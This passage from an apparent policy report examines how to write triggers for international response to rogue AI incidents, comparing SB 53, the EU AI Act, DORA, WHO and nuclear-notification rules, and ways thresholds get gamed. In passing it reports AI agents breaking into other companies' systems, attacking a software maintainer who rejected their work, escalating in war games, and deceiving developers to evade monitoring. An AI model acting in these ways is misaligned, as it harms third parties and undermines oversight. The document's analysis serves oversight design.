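The most direct evidence on wording comes from Leppo, who asked students at the University of Georgia about an imaginary alliance between the United States and a weaker country. Leppo varied how precise the agreement was and how serious the outside threat was. Students who read the precise version were more likely to agree that failing to help would harm America's reputation and that the United States had to fulfil its obligation. A greater threat increased the expected harm to reputation but not the sense of obligation. When the weaker country then asked for more independence from the United States, the students'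 sense of obligation weakened, but less so if the agreement was precise.

The participants were students in Georgia, and a national security council might respond differently. But the result supports the idea that precise wording makes inaction more damaging, without relying on an enemy's reaction. Leppo also surveyed South Koreans about an ally whose new leader was hostile to the alliance. They trusted the ally less and wanted to renegotiate, but they didn't think more precise terms would make their country safer. Precision seems to strengthen a promise from someone you more or less trust, but add little once you expect them to break it.

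### Simulated crises with cyberattacks and AI

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how the United States should respond to various attacks. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional one, even when both did the same damage. So a threshold defined only by damage might not match what the public would support. An AI incident could produce a similar gap, or a larger one, since the public may be slow to see it as an attack.

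Schneider also ran war games with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, which they describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The 580 participants played national leaders in a crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that they could disable the enemy's nuclear command systems by hacking, some that their own systems might be vulnerable, some both and some neither. Fear of being hacked mostly didn't lead players to use nuclear weapons early, before they lost them. Confidence was more dangerous, because teams that could hack the enemy became more willing to attack its nuclear forces.

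Some vulnerable teams also wanted to hand launch authority to lower-ranking commanders, or to automate it, so that an attack on their communications couldn't stop them from retaliating. That is an understandable way to make a threat more credible, but it also removes the people who might notice a false alarm. A coalition that expects to lose contact with its members during an incident would be tempted to do the same, though its responses would be less catastrophic.

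In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues let language models run eight imaginary countries over 14 simulated days, starting from an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would behave. The study also concerns AI systems advising or replacing a government, not ones that governments are trying to contain.

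### Facing a malfunction instead of an enemy

Deterrence cannot prevent an ordinary malfunction, so the dispute figures apply poorly to most rogue AI incidents. They are relevant mainly when a hostile state might cause or exploit an incident.

Unreliable promises may also have an advantage in disputes between countries that they lack in a rogue AI incident. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, found that less reliable alliances deter fewer disputes, but that the disputes are less likely to escalate, because a country that doubts its ally will make concessions instead of risking war. Concessions can't stop a model that is copying itself from one data centre to another.

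Evidence about how partners treat one another applies better to AI incidents. Leppo's students felt more bound by a precise agreement, and would presumably feel the same about a promise to isolate a server. The reliability figures are a rougher guide, since they concern promises to go to war. Governments will surely keep a promise to make a phone call more often than two-thirds of the time. A promise to shut down a profitable cloud region is more like a promise to go to war, though the losses would still be much smaller.

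Leaders may find it easier to back out of a commitment after an AI incident than after an invasion. Voters forgive a leader who cites new information, and the first days of an incident will produce plenty, much of it contradictory. A clause that lets a member reconsider "in light of new evidence" would therefore make it very easy to withdraw.

The Southeast Asian treaty and NATO's three-week wait in 2001 show another difficulty, which can arise even without an enemy. In both cases, the obligation depended on who had attacked as well as what had happened. A coalition that borrowed the NIST, NSA and CISA definition, which excludes incidents that an adversary directed, might also have to wait for investigators, and it would probably have much less than three weeks.

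Ambiguity would also confuse the coalition's own members. In the days before Britain entered the war in 1914, the French ambassador in London pleaded for an answer that Grey couldn't give, while France mobilised without knowing whether Britain would come to its aid. A government deciding whether to cut off its own data centres would be in much the same position if its partners had promised only to take appropriate measures.

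## Whether a trigger can be written that fires when it should

Precise wording helps only if it describes the right events. A trigger can fire when joint action is unnecessary (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is necessary (a missed incident), and making one failure rarer tends to make the other more common. Lawmakers have already written several incident thresholds that cover AI. California's did not fire when a rogue AI incident tested it in July 2026.

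### The break-in that California's law missed

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly gives the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

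- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

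*California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. It excludes harm that a model causes together with other software, unless the model contributed materially.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody was reported hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, which left only the clause on deception. That clause would have required someone to show that the models had deceived OpenAI itself and that this had increased the risk of a catastrophe.

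State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted without a user's request or its weights escaped. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased, but it could not have cited the absence of injuries as a reason not to report.

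Officials with discretion did act. California's attorney general began investigating after the attack and sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A lawsuit four months later may make developers more careful, but it can't contain an incident. The law is also changing. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His office announced the next steps on mandatory standards in November (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

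*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law's drafters did not mean it to launch an emergency response. The paper also says California still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so the gap could spread. According to *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, that federal bill would cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and three of its four triggers would not require any harm.

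### Europe's thresholds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. This means any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, whereas California's catastrophic threshold starts above 50.

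This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading Western developers have signed, adds deadlines. Another article of the Act sets reporting rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the underlying rules for such systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, so the general-purpose duty matters more for a rogue frontier model.

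The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, relies far more on numbers. It covers failures of computer systems, whatever their cause. An incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of a set of thresholds, or if an intruder gains malicious access that could lead to data loss.

| Rules | What a firm must report | Deadline |
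|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Four kinds of incident, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
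| DORA | Failures of critical services that cross two thresholds, such as more than 10% of clients or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more EU countries affected, or losses above €100,000 | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices |

The code's clause on cybersecurity breaches covers cyberattacks and the theft of weights, and applies as soon as a developer suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. Under that wording, the developer would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face within five days.

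DORA comes closest to setting a trigger that two officials would apply in the same way. It works because a bank can count the customers who are locked out of their accounts. An AI developer can usually see what its model did but not what happened to the people affected, so it would struggle to complete the same incident report.

### Ten incidents and eight questions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, made the most thorough attempt so far to write a trigger for international action on AI incidents. They reviewed the AI laws above and the emergency rules of other industries, drew up 27 possible criteria and kept eight. An official answers them in order:

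1. Was AI a cause? The official also records how confident the answer is, and keeps doubtful cases open.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, though Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own.
3. Does the incident meet a condition for immediate escalation? There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system.
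4. Is it part of a pattern of incidents with a common cause? If so, the official assesses them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Is it spreading across borders in a way that requires international coordination?
7. Has it done irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss, or does it reveal a hazard that other systems may share?

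A yes to question 3, 5, 6 or 7 leads to *escalation*, which mobilises other countries. A yes to question 8 alone leads to an *alert*, which gives them information or support. Everything else is discarded. Gomez and colleagues then applied the questions to ten real cases.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
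| People used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people without consent, at about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread across at least 12 jurisdictions |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence | Escalate | Cross-border pattern, including deaths |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | Severe harm once linked incidents were combined |
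| A linked network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm, and spread |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Hazard other systems may share |
| Police in India disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
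| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

Of the ten cases, the attack on the maintainer is the most like a rogue AI incident, and it is the only one the paper classes as loss of control by the AI system itself. In February 2026, a coding agent running on the OpenClaw platform submitted a change to a widely used software project. After the maintainer rejected it, the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

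This incident qualified only as an alert. Harm to one person's reputation scored 2 or 3 for severity, and nothing was spreading. On question 3, about control, Gomez and colleagues answered that the agent had stayed within its own computing environment and the developer could still intervene. But they also note that nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model. It is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that a system with an unknown operator could be shut down, so a strict reader would have answered question 3 the other way and escalated the case.

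An alert was probably a sensible response to a nasty blog post. But two conscientious duty officers could have made opposite decisions about this incident because they interpreted "confirmed" differently, and the framework is meant to remove such doubts. The ten cases also don't include an escaped frontier model, so the clause a coalition would rely on most has hardly been tested.

### Four ways to miss an incident

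Gomez and colleagues identify four faults in the way current laws define incidents. The most important for rogue AI is that the laws usually apply only once harm is confirmed. A developer may know that its model's weights have been stolen but have no way to find out what the thief did with them. By the time someone traces a death to the model, containment may be impossible. Gomez and colleagues would therefore escalate without confirmed harm where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. There is a precedent in the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which covers incidents that "could cause" severe disruption and requires an early warning within 24 hours.

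Laws also tend to judge each incident alone, but no single Grok image would have justified an international response. The twenty visa applications, one false homicide tip and several intrusions in Anthropic's 2026 incidents look fairly minor one at a time, but in each, a model that was meant to be doing a task in a test acted on the real world. DORA already treats recurring failures with the same apparent cause as one incident if they happen at least twice in six months. But any such window can miss a slow pattern. Gomez and colleagues found that their own rolling window might have broken the chain between the Russian operations, because each link had to appear before the previous one expired.

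Another fault is legal language that nobody can test quickly. An engineer who discovers at 3 a.m. that a model has been reading other people's files can't easily tell whether this is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and walking officials through real cases to find the unworkable phrases.

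Finally, the laws are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. If half a million people a week show signs of distress, a trigger that fires whenever there is harm would never stop firing, and people would learn to ignore it. A better trigger would fire when the number rose well above its usual level, but developers would have to agree on what to count and keep counting it.

Repairing these faults generally makes a trigger more sensitive. For example, Gomez and colleagues score irreversible harm with a number *D*, from 0 if people can restore everything to 1 if they can restore nothing. Since nobody knows *D* on the first day, they would act on the worst value consistent with the evidence so far. They justify this with an argument from environmental economics that keeping options open has value in itself when damage may be permanent and knowledge is improving. This is reasonable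 for an alert. But if the response is disruptive and hard to undo, the same argument is also a reason to wait, and a rule that starts from the worst case will often lead to responses that prove excessive.

The test provides only limited evidence that the framework works. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk, that other assessors might make different judgements, and that severity scales involve value judgements about which harms matter. The paper also contains inconsistencies. According to the discussion, the cases of psychological harm and Grok images did not reach level 4 in any category, but the results table gives the psychological harm case an aggregate score of 4. The targeting case was ruled out by a military exclusion, although by its own terms the framework has none. There was also no independent record of which incidents had needed an international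 response, so the test can't show how often the framework is right. And because all ten cases had already attracted public attention, the test shows almost nothing about how the questions would handle hundreds of dull reports.

### Diseases on a list and diseases before a committee

The World Health Organization (WHO) has used both a fixed trigger and a discretionary one since 2007. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS. For anything else, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread internationally, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify the WHO, even if they don't yet know the cause.

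The list works well for the diseases on it. Governments routinely report single human infections with new strains of bird flu. A laboratory test settles whether the trigger applies, and the government only has to send a report. But the new coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan in late 2019 was not quite SARS, so the four questions had to cover it. Those looser questions are there for cases the list misses, and a list drawn up for AI would also miss new kinds of incident.

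Declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" is a separate decision. The WHO's director-general makes it, on the advice of a committee of experts, and the record is uneven:

- *Swine flu, 2009.* The WHO declared an emergency on 25 April, ten days after an American laboratory identified the virus. The pandemic proved milder than feared, and critics accused the organisation of overreacting.
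- *Ebola in West Africa, 2014.* The WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working there, warned in June that it was out of control. The committee first met in August, and the declaration came on 8 August, after more than 900 deaths.
- *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 2018–2020.* The committee declined to recommend a declaration three times. The WHO made one on 17 July 2019, almost a year into the outbreak and after more than 1,600 deaths.
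- *Covid-19, 2020.* The committee split on 22 and 23 January. The WHO declared an emergency a week later, on 30 January.

Internal documents that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior WHO officials discussed declaring the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency in June 2014, but worried that this would anger the affected governments, damage their economies or disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. None of these concerns is part of the definition of an emergency. Memories of swine flu may well have added to the hesitation.

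The delay over Covid-19 was much shorter. An independent review panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. The panel was more troubled that many governments then spent February waiting to see what would happen. Chatham House also treats the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a cautionary tale. The declaration let the WHO make recommendations but did not compel anyone to follow them, so even a perfect trigger in January would have left governments free to wait.

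### Radiation that crosses a border

The Soviet government said nothing publicly when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden asked. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could convene both sides of the Cold War, and it had published guidelines on the subject the year before. This fits Chatham House's finding that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and expertise.

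The convention requires a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It puts no number on "significance", but the words "likely", "may" and "could" mean that a state must report before harm is confirmed, and they give a hesitant government more reason to do so. A similar clause for AI might cover a model that has reached, or may reach, computers in another country. However, almost any system connected to the internet may do that, so the clause would have to rely more on "significance" to limit which incidents must be reported.

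The IAEA later introduced a numerical event scale, in 1990, which runs from 1 to 7. It helps governments explain an accident to the public but is less useful for deciding what to do in the first hours. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, at 5 on 18 March and at 7 on 12 April, long after the evacuations had ended. A coalition that tied its responses to a severity score would have to act on the first score, which is likely to be wrong.

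Other countries can also detect a nuclear accident themselves, because radiation reaches their instruments. But detection doesn't always lead to notification. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106 that appeared to come from Russia, and no government ever reported a release. No comparable signal would reveal an AI model misbehaving on a private network, so an AI trigger depends more on what the developer notices and chooses to report.

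### A payout that waited for deaths

The World Bank tried the strictest approach in 2017, when it set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which raised up to $425 million from investors through bonds and similar contracts. Investors earned interest, but if an outbreak met published numerical conditions, some or all of their money would go automatically to poor countries fighting it, without a committee having to approve the payment.

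For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths, at least 20 of them in a second country. The 2018 outbreak in Congo killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful died in neighbouring Uganda, so the facility never paid out the investors' money. Its managers also had a smaller pot of cash they could release at their discretion, and they sent about $60 million of it. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, wrote in *Pandemic bonds* (2019) that the scheme was designed to fail because it waited until an outbreak was already large.

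For a coronavirus, 12 weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing. In mid-April 2020 the facility confirmed that Covid-19 had met the conditions and released about $196 million. This was 11 weeks after the WHO's much-criticised committee had acted. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second round of bonds that summer.

Before launching the scheme, the World Bank said it would have released $100 million as early as July 2014 for the West African Ebola outbreak, which spread through three countries. The scheme's conditions suited that epidemic but were not met in the next one, which stayed mostly in one country. AI incidents vary far more than Ebola outbreaks do, so a trigger calibrated to the break-in at Hugging Face could easily fail to fire in the next incident.

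Investors would not have bought the bonds unless they could price the conditions and an outside firm could check them against official figures, but those figures arrive late. The bonds Mengesha proposes, which AI developers would forfeit if they failed to act, would have the same problem, because a trigger reliable enough to settle a dispute over money may fire too late to help contain an incident.

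### Twenty false alarms for four or five real ones

Even a good trigger will produce mostly false alarms if the events it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a coalition receives 1,000 incident reports, of which 5 need joint action. A *sensitive* trigger catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly fires on 2% of the other 995. A *strict* trigger catches 60% and wrongly fires on 0.1%. All these figures are illustrative.

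| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.60 × 5 = 3 |
| Real cases missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0.02 × 995 ≈ 20 | 0.001 × 995 ≈ 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 18% | 75% |

Harmless reports so outnumber real ones that even a 2% error rate makes more than four in five of the sensitive trigger's alarms false. The chance that its first five alarms would all be false is more than one in three (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37), and a government that had shut down servers five times for nothing would be slow to do so again.

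The sensitive trigger catches 1.5 more real cases and causes about 19 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a real case does at least 12 or 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is surely true when the agreed response is a phone call, since a needless call does almost no harm, but it may well be false when the response is cutting off a cloud region that hospitals use. The best threshold depends on the response, so there is little point in arguing about it without specifying the response.

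SB 53's definition is an extreme version of the strict trigger. It will hardly ever produce a false alarm, which is useful when a report leads to drastic action. But SB 53 requires only a report to a state office, so its drafters accepted missed incidents to avoid false alarms that would have done little harm.

A coalition would also find it hard to tell how well its trigger works. A trigger that catches only 60% of serious incidents has about a one in three chance of catching at least four of the next five, which would make it look much better than it is. Banks can refine their thresholds against thousands of computer failures, but with only a few serious AI incidents a year, a coalition could take a decade to learn whether its wording works, and the models would have changed completely by then.

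### Whether a committee would do better

A committee sorting reports also misses incidents and raises false alarms, but it can use information that no drafter thought to mention. An experienced official would have seen at once that a model breaking into another company's systems mattered, whether or not anyone had been injured. The WHO's committee and the pandemic bonds can be compared on two outbreaks. In one, the committee acted 11 weeks earlier than the bonds. In the other, the committee acted late and the bonds never paid out.

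That comparison makes committees look better than they should, because the bonds were unusually badly suited to emergencies. The list of notifiable diseases, which requires a report within a day, is a better model of a fixed trigger. The WHO's declarations took between ten days and almost a year, and even ten days would be too long if an AI system were copying itself between data centres. Much of the time in 2014 passed before the committee met, because the rules did not require the director-general to convene it by a certain date.

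Committees also weigh things they are not supposed to. When the WHO's experts declined for the third time to call the Congolese outbreak an emergency, in June 2019, their acting chair said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because other countries might close their borders. The concern was humane, but the experts had been asked whether the outbreak met the definition. A committee of governments judging an AI incident would feel similar pressure if the model belonged to one of the most valuable companies in a member country, and that company would probably supply most of the evidence.

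Fixed triggers are also subject to such pressure, but it comes earlier, during drafting. Investors in the pandemic bonds stood to benefit from conditions that would seldom cost them money, and California passed SB 53 only after its governor had vetoed a broader bill. But people can examine a published trigger before anything goes wrong. In April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, Gomez and colleagues criticised SB 53's reliance on confirmed harm.

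## How a known threshold can be gamed

The people a published trigger is meant to restrain can read it too. They might keep their conduct just below it, avoid finding or reporting events that would set it off, set it off deliberately to hurt a competitor, or hurry to act before anyone reaches it. These kinds of gaming need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, a harsher response discourages developers from crossing the threshold but gives those who have crossed it more reason not to report it.

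### Staying just below the line

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagines parents who tell a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dangles his feet, which doesn't really count. Then he stands up and wades a little. Before long the parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight, although he never did anything very different from what they had just allowed.

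One way to game a known threshold is called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the 1940s, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off larger and larger pieces of their own party. A government might send a plane over a rival's border and, if anyone objects, say that the pilot got lost. If nobody objects, it sends more planes, and the first flight becomes a precedent.

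These tactics also work against vague commitments, possibly better. Schelling points out that no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so every commitment has some level below which it doesn't apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is. A government can test for it, and each test that goes unanswered may raise the level. With a precise line, the other side can at least see when a step has crossed it.

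The political scientist Dan Altman studies a close relative of salami tactics, the fait accompli, in which a state takes something quickly and leaves its opponent to accept the loss or start a war. His book *Taking Territory*, as summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small ones have continued. States that wanted territory before then often started a war and tried to occupy a lot of it, whereas they now more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war. Altman has also argued that red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable to faits accomplis, using the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis as test cases.

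Choosing a different line doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Altman and Miller examine the red lines that governments could set for another country's nuclear programme, such as enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and ask which weaknesses in each would let the country advance its programme while limiting the punishment. Israel's red line for Iran, for example, worked in the sense that Iran respected it, but Iran still got closer to a bomb. In September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew the line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. It marked roughly the point where Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make one weapon after further processing. Over the next year Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by converting some of it into a form meant for reactor fuel. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, so it could have crossed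 the line much faster if it had chosen to.

An AI developer could similarly train a model with slightly less computation than a law covers, or treat each of several related incidents as too minor to count. One defence is to add related events together, as DORA does with recurring computer failures. Another is to increase the response gradually with the seriousness of the incident, which removes the large benefit of staying just below a threshold.

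Schelling suggests a third defence for countries that can't set up reliable tripwires, "an occasional booby trap placed at random". A country that sometimes reacts when it didn't have to makes loopholes less inviting. A coalition would probably not tolerate random punishment, but it might accept random inspection. If it inspected a random one in ten of the incidents that developers had classed as minor, a developer who had wrongly downgraded ten incidents would have about a 65% chance of at least one being inspected (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

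### Not looking and not reporting

The number of known AI incidents in 2026 depended heavily on who was looking for them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more of its own (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) and at the same time announced a framework for reporting misalignment. By the end of the month OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report quoted in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). Most of these may well be trivial, but a regulator who counted reported incidents in June would have learned very little about how often models misbehaved.

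Companies were also slow to share their findings. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then emailed a general public inbox. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

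Neither delay can fairly be called an evasion of a trigger. OpenAI had wanted to finish its internal investigation first, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. No US federal law clearly required a report. New York and Illinois will require developers to report within 72 hours from the start of 2027, but they define incidents essentially as California does, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. The delays do show how companies behave when reporting is left to them.

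Reporting can also hurt the developer. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required it to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California sued the company over the same attack. OpenAI might have fared worse by staying silent, since Hugging Face was in a position to notice the break-in. But a developer whose model had misbehaved on a private network could conclude that staying silent is safer.

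Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 10 in lawsuits and bad publicity, and hiding it costs 30 if anyone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected cost of hiding it is 6, so the developer says nothing. Reporting is cheaper only when the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. A developer that never searches its logs may do better still, because it can't be guilty of hiding an incident it didn't know about.

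Governments face much the same choice when they discover a disease, because other countries may respond to an alert by restricting trade and travel. On 25 November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and by the next day several governments had restricted flights from southern Africa. *Concealing Disease* uses data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 to test whether slow reports come from an inability to detect outbreaks or an unwillingness to admit them. It finds evidence of unwillingness.

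*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), the most detailed study, looks at meningitis in Africa and follows 54 countries through two changes in the consequences of reporting. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated, and governments may have worried that reporting cases would draw attention to their own pilgrims. In 1996, the World Health Organization began offering subsidised vaccines to countries that could show an outbreak above a set size.

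The share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year after the first change, compared with the earlier trend, and rose by about six points a year after the second. The fall was much sharper in countries that had rarely had large outbreaks, which could claim to have none more plausibly than countries with a long history of epidemics. Reports of measles, which neither change affected, showed no similar pattern. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a comparison, the rise after 1996 remained clear, but the fall after 1988 became smaller and less certain. They caution that a study of this kind can't prove cause.

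If they are right, a coalition could encourage reports by offering something in return, such as technical help with containment or some protection from penalties. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A coalition would have to limit this protection carefully, because a developer could otherwise escape the consequences of a reckless act by reporting it.

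A coalition could also penalize silence more heavily. In *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Laxminarayan and Malani (2006) model "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. If a country would lose 10 by reporting and nothing by staying silent, it has a reason to stay silent. If it would lose 6 from suspicion alone, it would lose only 4 more by reporting. For AI, the coalition could restrict models whose developers can't show that they have searched for incidents. It should also count the reporting deadline from when the incident happened, or from when a competent search would have found it.

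None of this would help much if no developer could notice the incident. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. A coalition would have to learn about such a worm from its victims or from network operators.

US officials are still designing their own reporting process. According to Hoefer, the White House task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research at the Department of War, to work out how developers should alert the government. The terms of that process will affect whether other companies report incidents themselves, as Anthropic did with the visa applications.

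### Setting off the trigger to hurt someone else

Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords. The rule protects the owner from thieves, but anyone who knows the username can use it to lock the owner out. A coalition would create a similar weakness if it promised to cut off any developer whose model reached another company's servers. A competitor or hostile state could try to trigger the cutoff by making a developer's model misbehave or by submitting a false report.

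Members of the agreement can also game a known threshold. The Eisenhower administration feared that Chiang Kai-shek would provoke a war to bring in American forces, so a coalition should also expect its own members to set off a trigger when it suits them.

The temptation to stage a false alarm grows with the size of the response it triggers. If an alarm costs 2 units to arrange and the resulting automatic shutdown costs a competitor 50, the return is very good. If the alarm leads only to a phone call between duty officers, it is hardly worth arranging. Nobody appears to have tried this against an AI agreement, but no existing agreement has an automatic response worth exploiting. Anthropic's false homicide tip shows that police may receive a false report from an AI system even when nobody intended one.

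The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), which American exchanges set up with advice from large trading firms, considered whether a single traded product, such as a futures contract, should replace the S&P 500 index as the trigger for halting stock trading. It kept the index, partly because a brief imbalance between buyers and sellers can distort the price of one product and might halt the whole market by mistake. The group was worried about accidents, but using the index also protects against sabotage, since moving the share prices of 500 large companies is much harder than moving one price.

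A coalition could require evidence from two parties that are unlikely to be working together, such as the developer's logs and the cloud provider's records, but it would then miss more real incidents. If each source independently reveals 80% of them, only 64% will appear in both. The coalition could also punish false reports, but honest people would then hesitate to report anything they weren't sure about.

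A safer approach is to make the first automatic step brief and reversible. The first two levels of American stock-market trading halts last 15 minutes each, so triggering one maliciously would achieve fairly little. More damaging steps could require an official's approval. The risk of sabotage is one of the better arguments for discretion, because an attacker can plan around a published rule much more easily than around a suspicious duty officer. That officer would still need a way to tell a real incident from a staged one.

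### Rushing to act before the line is reached

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its stock markets. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

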